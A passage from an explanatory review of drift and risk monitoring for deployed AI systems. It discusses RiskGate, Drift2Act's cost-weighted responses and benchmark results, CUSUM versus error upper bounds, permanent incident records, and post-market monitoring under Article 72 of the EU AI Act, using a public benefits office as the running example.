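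Marín and Chaudhary describe RiskGate and provide worked examples, but leave quantitative tests to later work. Parts of the design also conflict with its stated aims. They say the system accepts false alarms to avoid missing danger, yet the algorithm that selects its drift thresholds receives a penalty of 2 for a false alarm and only 1 for a missed anomaly.

RiskGate also predicts when an agent will become unsafe, using a weighted average of three margins, for safety, fairness and stability. This average can stay positive after one margin has turned negative. For example, if the margins are 0.8, −0.1 and 0.8, the average with the paper's weights is 0.53. The prediction can therefore come too late, although the paper calls it conservative. Checking each margin separately would detect the violation, so the response should be based on that check.

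Another design, CENTRY, estimates how much a system's data, hardware and model each contribute to its risk, and adjusts their use accordingly. Banerjee and Raju (2026) support the design with theorems and an illustrative example.

### Matching the response to the drift

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes Drift2Act, a controller that chooses among several responses. It estimates the probability of no drift, covariate shift, concept drift, and drift confined to a subgroup from changes in the inputs, the model's confidence and its calibration. A table gives the expected benefit of each response in each of these four situations. The controller weights the benefits by the probabilities and subtracts the cost of each response.

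| Response | Cost in the paper's units |
|---|---|
| Recalibrate the model's probabilities | 0.2 |
| Hand selected cases to a person | 0.3 |
| Adapt the model to recent inputs | 1.0 |
| Return to an earlier version | 1.5 |
| Retrain | 12.0 |

The controller can also request true labels, at 0.05 units each. It uses a random sample of them to calculate an upper bound on the recent error rate. While this bound is below the accepted limit, the controller chooses only inexpensive corrections. If the bound exceeds the limit, it hands cases to people and plans a rollback to an earlier version or retraining. A waiting period after each of these two steps keeps the controller from repeating them too often.

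Lamaakal and colleagues tested the controller on two streams of benchmark images and one stream with artificial drift. The risk limit was 20%, and labels arrived 50 steps late. The table shows the results for tissue images from several hospitals.

| Method | Safety violations | Recovery time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms without a response | 46 | 210 | 3.2 |
| Constant adaptation | 3 | 74 | 58.0 |
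| Controller without the upper bound | 7 | 98 | 18.7 |
| Complete controller | 0 | 62 | 24.6 |

On all three streams, the complete controller had fewer violations than the version without the upper bound: 0 against 7, 1 against 11, and 0 against 8. This comparison is more informative than the one with a monitor that never responds, because such a monitor is easy to beat. The researchers report no margins of error, and the costs are their own assumptions. They assign a very low cost to handing cases to people, but this would be a greater burden for an office that had to find staff for hundreds of extra claims a day.

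The upper bound is also much easier to use with a 20% limit than with the lower limits that rare harms require. If the benefits office finds four errors in 200 audits, even an ordinary 95% upper bound is about 4.5%, and a bound that stays valid under repeated checks is higher. With a 3% limit, the controller would send claims to caseworkers on most days when the system is working normally. To avoid this, the office would have to calculate the bound from several weeks of audits, which would delay its response to a real problem. CUSUM doesn't have this problem because it raises an alarm only when there is evidence that the risk has risen, whereas Drift2Act intervenes unless there is evidence that the risk is acceptable.

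Benchmark tests don't show how any of these controllers would perform in deployment, where a wrong intervention also causes harm. In a benefits office, it seems reasonable to let software automatically send more claims to caseworkers, but to keep people in charge of retraining and the return to full automation.

### What a fading score forgets

A time-decayed score gives an old incident almost no weight, however severe it was. Suppose a one-day fault raises the error rate to 10%. With γ = 0.9, this adds 0.8 points to the expected score that evening, 0.03 points 30 days later, and practically nothing after a year. If the same fault returns every spring, the earlier occurrences have almost no effect on the score.

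This is correct for an estimate of current risk, but the office also has to decide whether to trust a vendor, reinstall an old version or give an agent more permissions. For such decisions, a severe incident three years ago can matter more than last week's average.

The office should therefore keep a permanent incident record beside the score. Each entry should give the dates, the software version, the cause, the repair, how many people were harmed and how badly, and whether they received a remedy. A reset should never delete an entry. AgentCap has part of such a record. Its trust score recovers, but its audit log keeps every refusal, along with the agent, the permission requested and the reason.

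An incident should stay on a system's record permanently without counting against the system forever. If the office just adds up incidents, the oldest system will look the most dangerous. People who consult the record need to know how long each system has been in service and whether the cause of each incident still exists.

### Article 72 of the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to set up and document post-market monitoring, which means monitoring after the system has gone on sale or into service. The provider is the organisation that develops the system or puts its name on it, usually the software vendor in the example. It must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime. The data may come from users such as the benefits office, and must allow the provider to judge whether the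 system still meets the act's requirements for high-risk systems. The monitoring must follow a written plan, which is part of the technical documentation.

According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has postponed this duty, along with the others for high-risk systems. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include assessing eligibility for public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

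A CUSUM chart can be one of the analyses in such a plan, but it doesn't satisfy Article 72 by itself. The requirements also cover data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity, and a harmful-error rate can stay at 2% while any of these gets worse. Marín and Chaudhary link RiskGate to the act's articles on risk management, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness, but not to Article 72. A provider would still have to write the plan, arrange for offices to send their audit results, and document what it did with them.
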